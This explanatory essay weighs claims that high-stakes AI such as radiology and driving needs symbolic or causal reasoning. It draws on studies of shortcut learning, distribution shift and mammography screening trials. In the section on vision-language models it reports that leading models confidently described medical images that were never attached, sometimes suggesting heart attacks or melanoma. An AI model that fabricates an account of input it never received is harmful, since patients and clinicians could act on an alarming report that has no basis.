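# Does trustworthy AI need more than pattern recognition? The evidence from radiology, driving and other high-stakes fields

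## What is the claim that trustworthy AI needs more than pattern recognition?

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, underlies most of the artificial intelligence now in use, from photo search and chatbots to software that reads X-rays. Researchers have disagreed for almost as long as the field has existed about whether such learning is enough by itself. An older tradition, symbolic AI, builds systems out of explicit rules and logic, and a third camp wants to combine the two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known member of that third camp, claims that learned pattern recognition is good enough for low-stakes work, but that radiology, driving and other fields where a mistake can kill need systems that also reason with symbols. The computer scientist Judea Pearl shares much of this diagnosis but thinks the missing element is knowledge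 of cause and effect.

### How a network learns, and the terms of the dispute

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) explains how one is trained, using the example of handwritten digits. Input units hold the brightness of each pixel in an image. They connect through several hidden layers to output units, one for each digit, and every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. The developers then feed in an image that somebody has labelled as a 2 and measure how far the output is from that label. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it: the new value of a weight w is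 w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η sets the size of the adjustment. After enough repetitions, the formula gives the right digit for most of the images and for new images that resemble them, although nobody has written a rule for what a 2 looks like. The network that set off the current boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

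Much of the dispute is about inputs that do not resemble the training examples. In 1997 Marcus trained simple three-layer networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they output 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training never adjusted the output unit for the last digit to switch on. A person would probably have drawn the rule "copy the input" from the same examples, but the networks had fitted a formula that matches copying only when the last digit is 0.

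Marcus told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that this was an early case of what researchers now call distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained a system and the cases it meets in use. The photo search on a phone gives an everyday example. It finds the rabbit that looks like other people's rabbit pictures, and it may miss the one in strange light or half behind a bush. (Networks can also go wrong through shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with what the system should detect.)

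A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and it can be used to calculate the effect of an action. Marcus's example is height and vocabulary. The two rise together among children, so a network could learn to predict either from the other. The prediction would be accurate, but a parent couldn't use it to work out whether a growth spurt would teach a child new words. In a causal model, growing up increases both height and vocabulary, but height does not affect vocabulary, so the growth spurt would have no effect on the child's vocabulary. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, Pearl complains that present systems generate their outputs from statistical patterns and lack this kind of understanding altogether.

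A symbolic component applies explicit rules, logic or program code to named objects and variables. For example, hospital record software shows a warning if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B. The rule works for new patients because "the patient" is a variable, so the rule does not depend on their resembling earlier ones. It can still be poor medicine. Doctors ignore such warnings about half the time, according to the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. A system that combines learned and symbolic components is called hybrid, or neurosymbolic.

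### The prediction about radiologists, and Marcus's reply

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He said people should stop training new radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years", a hedge that The New Republic quotes but Marcus's later retelling leaves out.

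The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody objected, though two other leading researchers were on stage with Hinton. Gans separates the forecast in Hinton's remark from the advice. The forecast that machines would take over reading images was within Hinton's expertise, but how many doctors a country should train depends on many things outside it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong, though not the direction.

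Marcus opened his essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), with Hinton's prediction and the observation that not one radiologist had lost a job to a machine. The survival of those jobs is weak evidence for his case because it shows little about what the machine lacks. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, Spanish radiologists point out that Hinton was wrong partly because he took radiology to be only pattern recognition. Radiologists also weigh patients' histories and take responsibility for decisions, so the profession could survive even if a machine read every image perfectly.

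The essay's better argument is about the consequences of error. Marcus wrote that deep learning is at its best where rough results will do. He would keep a phone that confused baby photos of his two children, but of radiology and driverless cars he wrote, "When a single error can cost a life, it's just not good enough." He saw the greatest danger in outliers, cases that differ substantially from the training data. His example was a Tesla in its "Full Self Driving" mode that came upon a person in the middle of the road holding up a stop sign. The car did not recognise the person, whom the sign partly hid, or the sign, which was not in its usual place at the roadside, and the human driver had to take over. Marcus inferred from the car's behaviour that the scene was too far outside the training data, but he offered no evidence of what Tesla's data contained. One episode can show that such failures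 happen, but not how often.

He went on to give four reasons for hybrids. First, much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and a system that has to relearn all of it from raw data does needless work. Second, deep learning struggled even with arithmetic, which follows strict rules. Third, symbols are better suited to reasoning through complicated scenarios, representing how parts make up wholes and querying large databases. They also suit formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, which microprocessor makers rely on. Fourth, networks are black boxes, and their developers often cannot tell why an answer was wrong or what to do about it except gather more data.

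The complaint about arithmetic is now the most outdated as a criticism of products. A current chatbot can avoid the failure by passing a long multiplication to a program, though this is roughly what Marcus recommended. The complaints about verification and black boxes have held up better. They concern what engineers can find out about a system, so they would still apply to a network that never made a mistake.

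None of this is a rejection of deep learning, as MIT Technology Review (2018) noted when the earlier paper appeared. In that paper Marcus called deep learning "one tool among many". He thought it excellent at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories when there is plenty of data and the test cases closely resemble the training cases. He argued in 2018 that other techniques had to supplement it "if we are to reach artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine with human-like flexibility across unfamiliar problems. Software that looks for lung nodules does not need that flexibility. Some of his arguments, such as the one that a network cannot explain how to free a rope from bicycle spokes, therefore apply poorly to narrow systems in high-stakes fields, though his argument about outliers applies well.

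### Three claims in one

The essay combines claims that can be true or false independently, so it helps to ask separately what observations would support or count against each one.

The performance claim is that learned systems fail too often on rare cases. "Too often" has to be judged against people, who also make mistakes. El Espectador gives an estimate of 3 to 5 percent for the average human error rate in diagnostic imaging. The claim gains support if learned systems, tested on data from places that supplied none of their training examples, do more harm than competent people at the same task, particularly in unusual situations that people handle easily. It is weakened if the systems cause less serious harm than people over a record long enough to contain many such situations. Langlotz expects that a system more reliable on average than an expert radiologist will still make some errors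 that a human would not. Measurement can't settle whether such a system fails "too often", because that depends on whether one counts total harm or objects to the new errors as such.

The design claim is that a trustworthy system needs causal or symbolic parts. Symbolic parts need not be causal, since a rule that warns about a drug interaction can work without any account of why the drugs interact. Because this is a claim of necessity, one purely learned system that proved reliable enough in a high-stakes field would refute it for that field. The claim is harder to support, because a hybrid that beats a network proves little unless both had the same data and task, and unless more training, or a second network in place of the symbolic part, would have helped less. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published 2026 paper by Case and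 Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of a public set of abstract puzzles. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, the program reached 31.53 percent on a contest leaderboard, and the paper concludes that the combination beats either alone. But combining two different networks can also beat either one, so the gain does not show that the symbolic part was necessary.

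A larger difficulty is that "hybrid" can be defined too broadly for the design claim to be tested. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, and the philosopher Jacob Browning had suggested that networks might learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* answered that a learned hybrid is still a hybrid, and that any system which uses both symbols and networks qualifies. By that standard, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* can call Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, "plainly neurosymbolic". In a post of May 2026, Marcus described the laboratories' use of such tools as "absolute vindication". But every network in commercial use runs inside ordinary software. If that is enough to make a hybrid, no product could count against the claim. The claim becomes testable when the explicit part has to deal with the substance of the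 task, such as what a stop sign requires of a driver, and when removing that part makes the system worse on unusual cases.

Marcus's recent statements also vary in strength. In the May post, he describes neurosymbolic tools as a necessary part of the solution. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the weaker claim that such approaches are the most promising path, particularly where an application requires explainability and trustworthiness. A reliable system built purely on deep learning would not contradict this weaker claim.

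The assurance claim is that nobody can show a well-performing system to be safe unless it has causal or symbolic parts. Marcus gives an early form of it in the 2018 paper, citing a comparison by the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou. Aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees for its components. Evidence for the claim would be networks that pass every test and then fail in unforeseen ways that engineers could have ruled out by proof in a system with explicit parts. Evidence against it would be a safety argument that relies on testing, monitoring and operating limits around an unexplained network, and that holds up over years of use. Even with explicit parts, a proof may not cover the whole system. An engineer may prove that a car's rules always make it brake for a reported stop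 sign, but the proof doesn't guarantee braking if the learned camera system fails to report the sign. Marcus also allowed in 2018 that opacity might not matter if a system were robust and self-contained enough.

### Is "pattern recognition" the right description?

The term "pattern recognition" describes some systems better than others. It fits the typical radiology tool, which looks for a single finding in one type of image, according to Gans, who draws on the writer Deena Mousa. It also fitted most of deep learning in 2018, when Marcus defined the technique as essentially a statistical way of classifying patterns and put its other uses in a footnote. Whether it fits current language models is disputed.

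These models generate text rather than sort inputs into categories. Most are transformers, which take in the whole prompt at once and then predict the reply word by word, as Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* explains. They can use the same procedure to work through a problem in stages, writing out intermediate steps that each become part of the text from which they predict the next. Developers now train models to do this, for instance by rewarding chains of steps that end in a correct answer. They also train them to use tools. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes the process: the model requests an action, a conventional program known as a harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The column cites a university estimate that 98.4 percent of Claude Code's published code is infrastructure around that simple loop.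 It also contrasts this design with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules contained a specialist's knowledge. In the newer design, the knowledge comes from the model, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. A system can therefore contain a large amount of symbolic code and still rely on the learned model for medical or legal judgement.

Those who still describe AI models as pattern recognizers point to how the models fail. El Español's *La ilusión de la inteligencia* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Apple researchers took school mathematics problems and changed only names, numbers and irrelevant details. Accuracy fell for nearly every model. When the researchers added a remark that some of the figs in a basket were slightly overripe, models tried to use it in the calculation. The results describe the models of that time, though the method remains a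 fair test for newer ones. LeCun makes a more general objection in an interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, saying that a language model has gigantic memory and retrieval but does not invent new solutions.

On the other side, the Yale linguist Tom McCoy argues that advanced models pick up symbolic structure from their vast training data. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that he compares this to a pointillist painting, whose dots mean little up close but form a picture from further back. If he is right, a system can acquire something like symbols by learning patterns, and the distinction between the two is much weaker than the phrase "more than pattern recognition" suggests.

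Part of the disagreement comes from using "pattern recognition" to mean both the method of training and the procedure that the trained network carries out. Fitting a formula to examples is pattern learning by any account, but that doesn't settle what the formula does with a new case. Marcus has written that a system could of course learn to manipulate symbols, but that he doubts current networks do so reliably. Researchers can test this by changing the names and numbers in a problem, adding an irrelevant detail, or going outside the range of the training data, as Marcus did with the odd numbers, and checking whether the answers stay right.

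## Why do learned systems fail on cases unlike their training data?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the examples that its developers collected. Write x for an input such as an X-ray, y for its correct label, f(x) for the network's answer, and ℓ for a loss function, which gives a larger number the worse the answer is. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

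(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

over the n examples. Nothing in this formula depends on which part of the image produced the answer, so a network that relies on a label in the corner of the film can score as well as one that relies on the lung. Rare cases also count for very little. If one road scene in ten thousand contains a person holding up a stop sign, a network that gets all of those scenes wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

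Developers then measure the error on a test set, a random selection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, with the same mix of patients, machines and habits. The model's average error on the test set is therefore a good estimate of its average error on future cases from that distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a contract about a model's aggregate performance. The contract does not cover a second hospital with different scanners and patients, where the error could be much higher. Marcus's copying networks failed on every odd number, although they would probably have done well on a test set of even numbers.

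### An invented example

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a lung disease. Staff take a portable scanner to the beds of the sickest patients, and the scanner prints a small mark on its images. The presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis in 90 percent of the training images. The presence or absence of the real finding, a cloudy patch in the lung, matches it in 80 percent, because some patches are faint and others have harmless causes. At a second hospital, every scanner prints the mark on a random half of its images.

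| What the network follows | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner mark | 90% | 50% |
| The real finding | 80% | 80% |

A developer who chooses by test score at the first hospital will choose the wrong network, the one that relies on the mark. A network that uses both the mark and the lung finding scores no higher. If errors in the two clues are independent, the mark is right and the finding wrong in 18 percent of images (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8). The mark is therefore more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate network makes the same diagnoses as one that ignores the lung.

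More images from the first hospital would only confirm this. Images from the second would help once they made up more than a quarter of the training data, because the mark would then agree with the diagnosis in fewer than 80 percent of all images. But a network that could tell the two hospitals apart might use the mark at the first and the finding at the second. With equal numbers of images from each, it would score 85 percent, compared with 80 percent for using the finding at both. Its behaviour at a third hospital would be unpredictable.

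### Radiographs from other hospitals

Something close to this happened with real X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the first two and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing on data from places that supplied no training data. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

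The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those two, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 also overstated how well it detected pneumonia from the lungs, since it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the difference probably came from the network telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled set. Another network correctly identified the source hospital for over 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

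To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals where it was trained. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This experiment is the strongest part of the study. The comparisons with Indiana are fairly imprecise because its images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks did significantly worse outside their training hospitals in three of the study's five comparisons.

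The pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many research groups had reported accurate detection of COVID-19 on chest X-rays after training networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another. A network could therefore separate the two groups by any consistent difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Valencia, Spain.

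DeGrave and colleagues then altered the images to find the cause. Radiographs carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds.

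The usual advice is to test at another hospital, which can expose a shortcut, but the same paper shows that a good external score does not prove that a network has learned to recognize the disease. Patient positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in both of the paper's datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass an external test. However, the COVID-19 datasets were close to the worst possible design, and the study provides little evidence of how often carefully collected data lead to the same result.

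### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

In the invented example, the system learned the shortcut because that rule was more accurate at the first hospital. D'Amour and colleagues describe a separate problem, which they call underspecification. The same training procedure could produce many different networks with nearly the same test error, and nothing in the training data determines which one it produces.

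In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets chance choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

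The medical version of the experiment used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. On the four familiar types of camera, two of the networks gave probabilities that matched the real frequency of disease equally well, but on the fifth type, how well they matched differed clearly. A clinic using one of the ten networks could not have predicted from the standard test score how the network would behave with a new camera.

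The choice of network design can also affect how well a system handles unfamiliar data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the ranking of two designs reversed when researchers moved from one collection of chest X-rays to another. Heat maps suggested that one design had concentrated on the upper right lung, where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the first collection. Heat maps show only roughly which parts of an image affect a network's output, so this explanation for the reversal is plausible but not proven.

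Underspecification is mixed evidence for the claim that trustworthy systems need causal or symbolic parts. Ordinary training sometimes produces a network that copes better with the new conditions, and such a network need not be less accurate on data like its training data. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, whose reliance on gender stereotypes varied widely between training runs and was only weakly related to accuracy. But picking the better network requires information that the usual test does not provide, such as photographs from the new camera.

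### Medical questions without the image

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, have another possible shortcut in the wording of the question. Researchers can test for it by removing the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with the image, then without it.

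| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |

A good description of the patient may be enough to answer a question without the image, even for a doctor, so a high score without images is not necessarily a fault. The last column is more troubling, since guessing would give 20 percent. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20 percent. The model had therefore probably been using familiar combinations of question and options, some of which it may have memorised.

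Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images, because repeating its earlier answers would have scored at most 17 percent.

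Later models still have this problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without any images. In a separate test, leading models were asked about images that had not been attached, and on average they confidently described them more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from non-existent medical images leaned towards serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report instead of an error message.

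Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from the largest chest X-ray benchmark of this kind. Without seeing any X-rays, it outscored every leading model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This result is mainly about the benchmark, which cannot measure X-ray reading if a model can win without the images. The team proposes deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this reduced GPT-5.1's score from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The drop exaggerates the model's weakness, because the remaining questions are those whose wording leads the models to a wrong answer.

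Swapping images avoids this difficulty. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems with public weights 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should have stayed the same if the second patient had the same label for the finding, and changed if the label was the opposite. Two of the eight were controls that received only text. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything, and another model changed its answers without regard to the label. The other four used the image, but they changed only 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers when the label was reversed. The systems' confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked, so users could not have used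 confidence to identify the well-founded answers.

The extent of the problem also depends on the task. For *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing examinations. The commercial models scored 5.7 points lower without them on the physicians' questions and 39.8 points lower on those for public health nurses, while specialised medical models showed little sign of using images. In *IMCBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations, removing the image clearly lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6, but the drop for GPT-5.2 was too uncertain to count as a difference. These results may not hold for the newer models released since.

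Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training formula. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They prove that ignoring the image raises the lowest loss a model can reach by I(A; V | Q), the amount of information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answers can be predicted from the questions alone, this quantity is close to zero and training barely distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that doesn't. The quantity is exactly zero for 452 of the questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used, because the finding was always present and a model could score 100 percent on them by always answering yes. Training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss formula has no term for how a model should respond to them.

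### How well the remedies work

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. They trained models to answer a question when it came with its proper image, and to decline when it came with a blank image, an unrelated image or a wrong image from the same field. Across 15 versions of ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to these faulty inputs fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, which is the mistake a hospital would find hardest to notice. The training also made one model wrongly decline 3.5–25 percent of valid images across four runs. Still, the improvement came from learning alone, without any symbolic component.

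Developers can counter a shortcut with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. In the invented example, they could paste the scanner mark onto a random half of the images so that it is useless as a clue. This works only for a shortcut that somebody has thought of, so removing unsuspected ones takes other methods.

Collecting training data from more places may help. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on data from two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on only one of them, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the gain is uncertain. If the disease is more common in some of the training locations than in others, the score on new images from those same locations can also greatly overstate how well the network will do elsewhere. Careful selection of the data matters too. *Training certified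 detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that additional data do not necessarily help, though more accurate labels and less biased data can.

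Larger pretraining has a better record. In this approach, a network learns first from a huge general collection and then from the task's own examples. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a bigger network pretrained this way scored 55.5 percent on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7 percent for the standard one. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the scores were 52.0 and 25.9 percent. Retrained versions still varied about five times as much on those photographs as on ordinary test images. In radiology, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) finds that transfer from the NIH collection to another one was better after pretraining on unlabelled images than after the usual pretraining on labelled everyday photographs.

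Models can also learn differences between hospitals during pretraining. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more strongly by centre than by biological type. The review notes that a model may contain such information without using it for a diagnosis. But when researchers deliberately linked the centre to the diagnosis, easier access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

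Machine-learning researchers have also designed many training methods for distribution shift, some based on causal ideas, but none has reliably solved the problem. According to *DISCERN* (2026), ordinary training does well against these methods in controlled comparisons, and studies in intensive care found that the best way to adapt a model depended on the new hospital's data.

### People take shortcuts too

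Defenders of deep learning can fairly reply that shortcuts are not unique to machines. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an influential paper, introduces the idea through biological neural networks before turning to artificial ones. Relying on a shortcut can also be reasonable. A radiologist who knows that an image comes from an intensive-care ward will expect more disease, and will usually be right. The clue does harm when its connection with the disease changes and the reader keeps relying on it in the same way.

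Doctors use shortcuts every day, so it is reasonable to judge a machine by whether it copes as well as they do when a clue stops working, rather than by whether it uses shortcuts at all. The evidence so far suggests that doctors cope better. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent. Those systems were not the strongest available. However, when the researchers replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, one of the systems, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer 1,599 times, nearly always saying that the picture showed no chest.

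Explanations are a weaker safeguard with these models than with people. A radiologist can point to the shadow that led to a diagnosis, and although people explain their own reasoning imperfectly, the radiologist has at least seen the film. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details that models cited when given an image and those they cited without one.

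## How well do learned systems read medical images in practice?

Most studies of medical AI run a program on stored images and compare its answers with doctors' earlier diagnoses. Clinical trials measure what happens when doctors use the program on patients. The largest trials so far are in breast screening, where the task is narrow and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed.

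### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading assisted by a program called Transpara. The program scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

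In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 percent less reading, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The trial's primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were found before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a 20 percent increase as the most they would accept, and the top of the interval, an 18 percent increase, fell only just within that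 limit. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduced them.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get the all-clear, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which for the AI group gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). The gain in sensitivity is not clear proof of benefit, because the figure also rises if screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

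Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but the known total was about 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the control group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while the rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the additional cancers must therefore reflect detection one or more rounds early, overdiagnosis, or chance differences between the groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), written by an expert panel, considers the benefit genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but harmless, slow-growing tumours can also be small when screening finds them. A lower cancer rate in the AI group at the next round would be better evidence of early detection. None of the trial's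 analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The German PRAIM study included over four times as many women but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two of 119 radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers did. The program, Vara, tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but Vara rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the region marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

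After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. The share of women called back for further tests was about the same. The increase depends heavily on the adjustment, since the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which moved cancers into the control group. The team had to change its analysis plan to give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, showed almost none, so the correction probably worked. A randomised trial would not have needed this correction. Some of the paper's authors also work for the company that makes Vara.

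Overdiagnosis is a more serious worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether PRAIM's additional detections reduced interval cancers.

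Both programs are built on convolutional neural networks, a type of network designed for images. Eisemann and colleagues trained Vara's networks on more than two million of them. Neither paper describes a causal model or a symbolic component that interprets the mammogram. Explicit rules do appear around the networks, such as the score above which a second radiologist reads the examination. But these rules contain no knowledge of tumours, so they do not make the programs hybrids in any sense that could test Marcus's claim. (PRAIM did use a causal graph, but only in its statistical analysis.)

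Learned systems with no documented causal or symbolic parts have improved cancer detection in two national programmes, which counts against the broadest form of the claim that high-stakes work needs such parts. But the radiologists in both studies supplied whatever reasoning the networks lacked. The results also do not show how the programs handle rare tumours. MASAI had fewer than 100 interval cancers in each group, too few to compare unusual types, and it tested one program in one country.

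### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some chest X-ray software can issue a report by itself when it classifies a film as normal with high confidence. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has European certification for this use. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems and concluded that they are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the studies were prospective, meaning that they followed new examinations as they came in.

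Accuracy figures in this field are easy to misread. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the software passes to a doctor. Patients with a "normal" report are more concerned with how often such reports are wrong, which also depends on how many people in the group are ill. The table shows both measures for five of the studies. The percentages are calculated from counts in the review. Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct most of these counts from published accuracy figures.

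| Patients | Films | Films that were abnormal | Sensitivity | "Normal" reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.1% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 11% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
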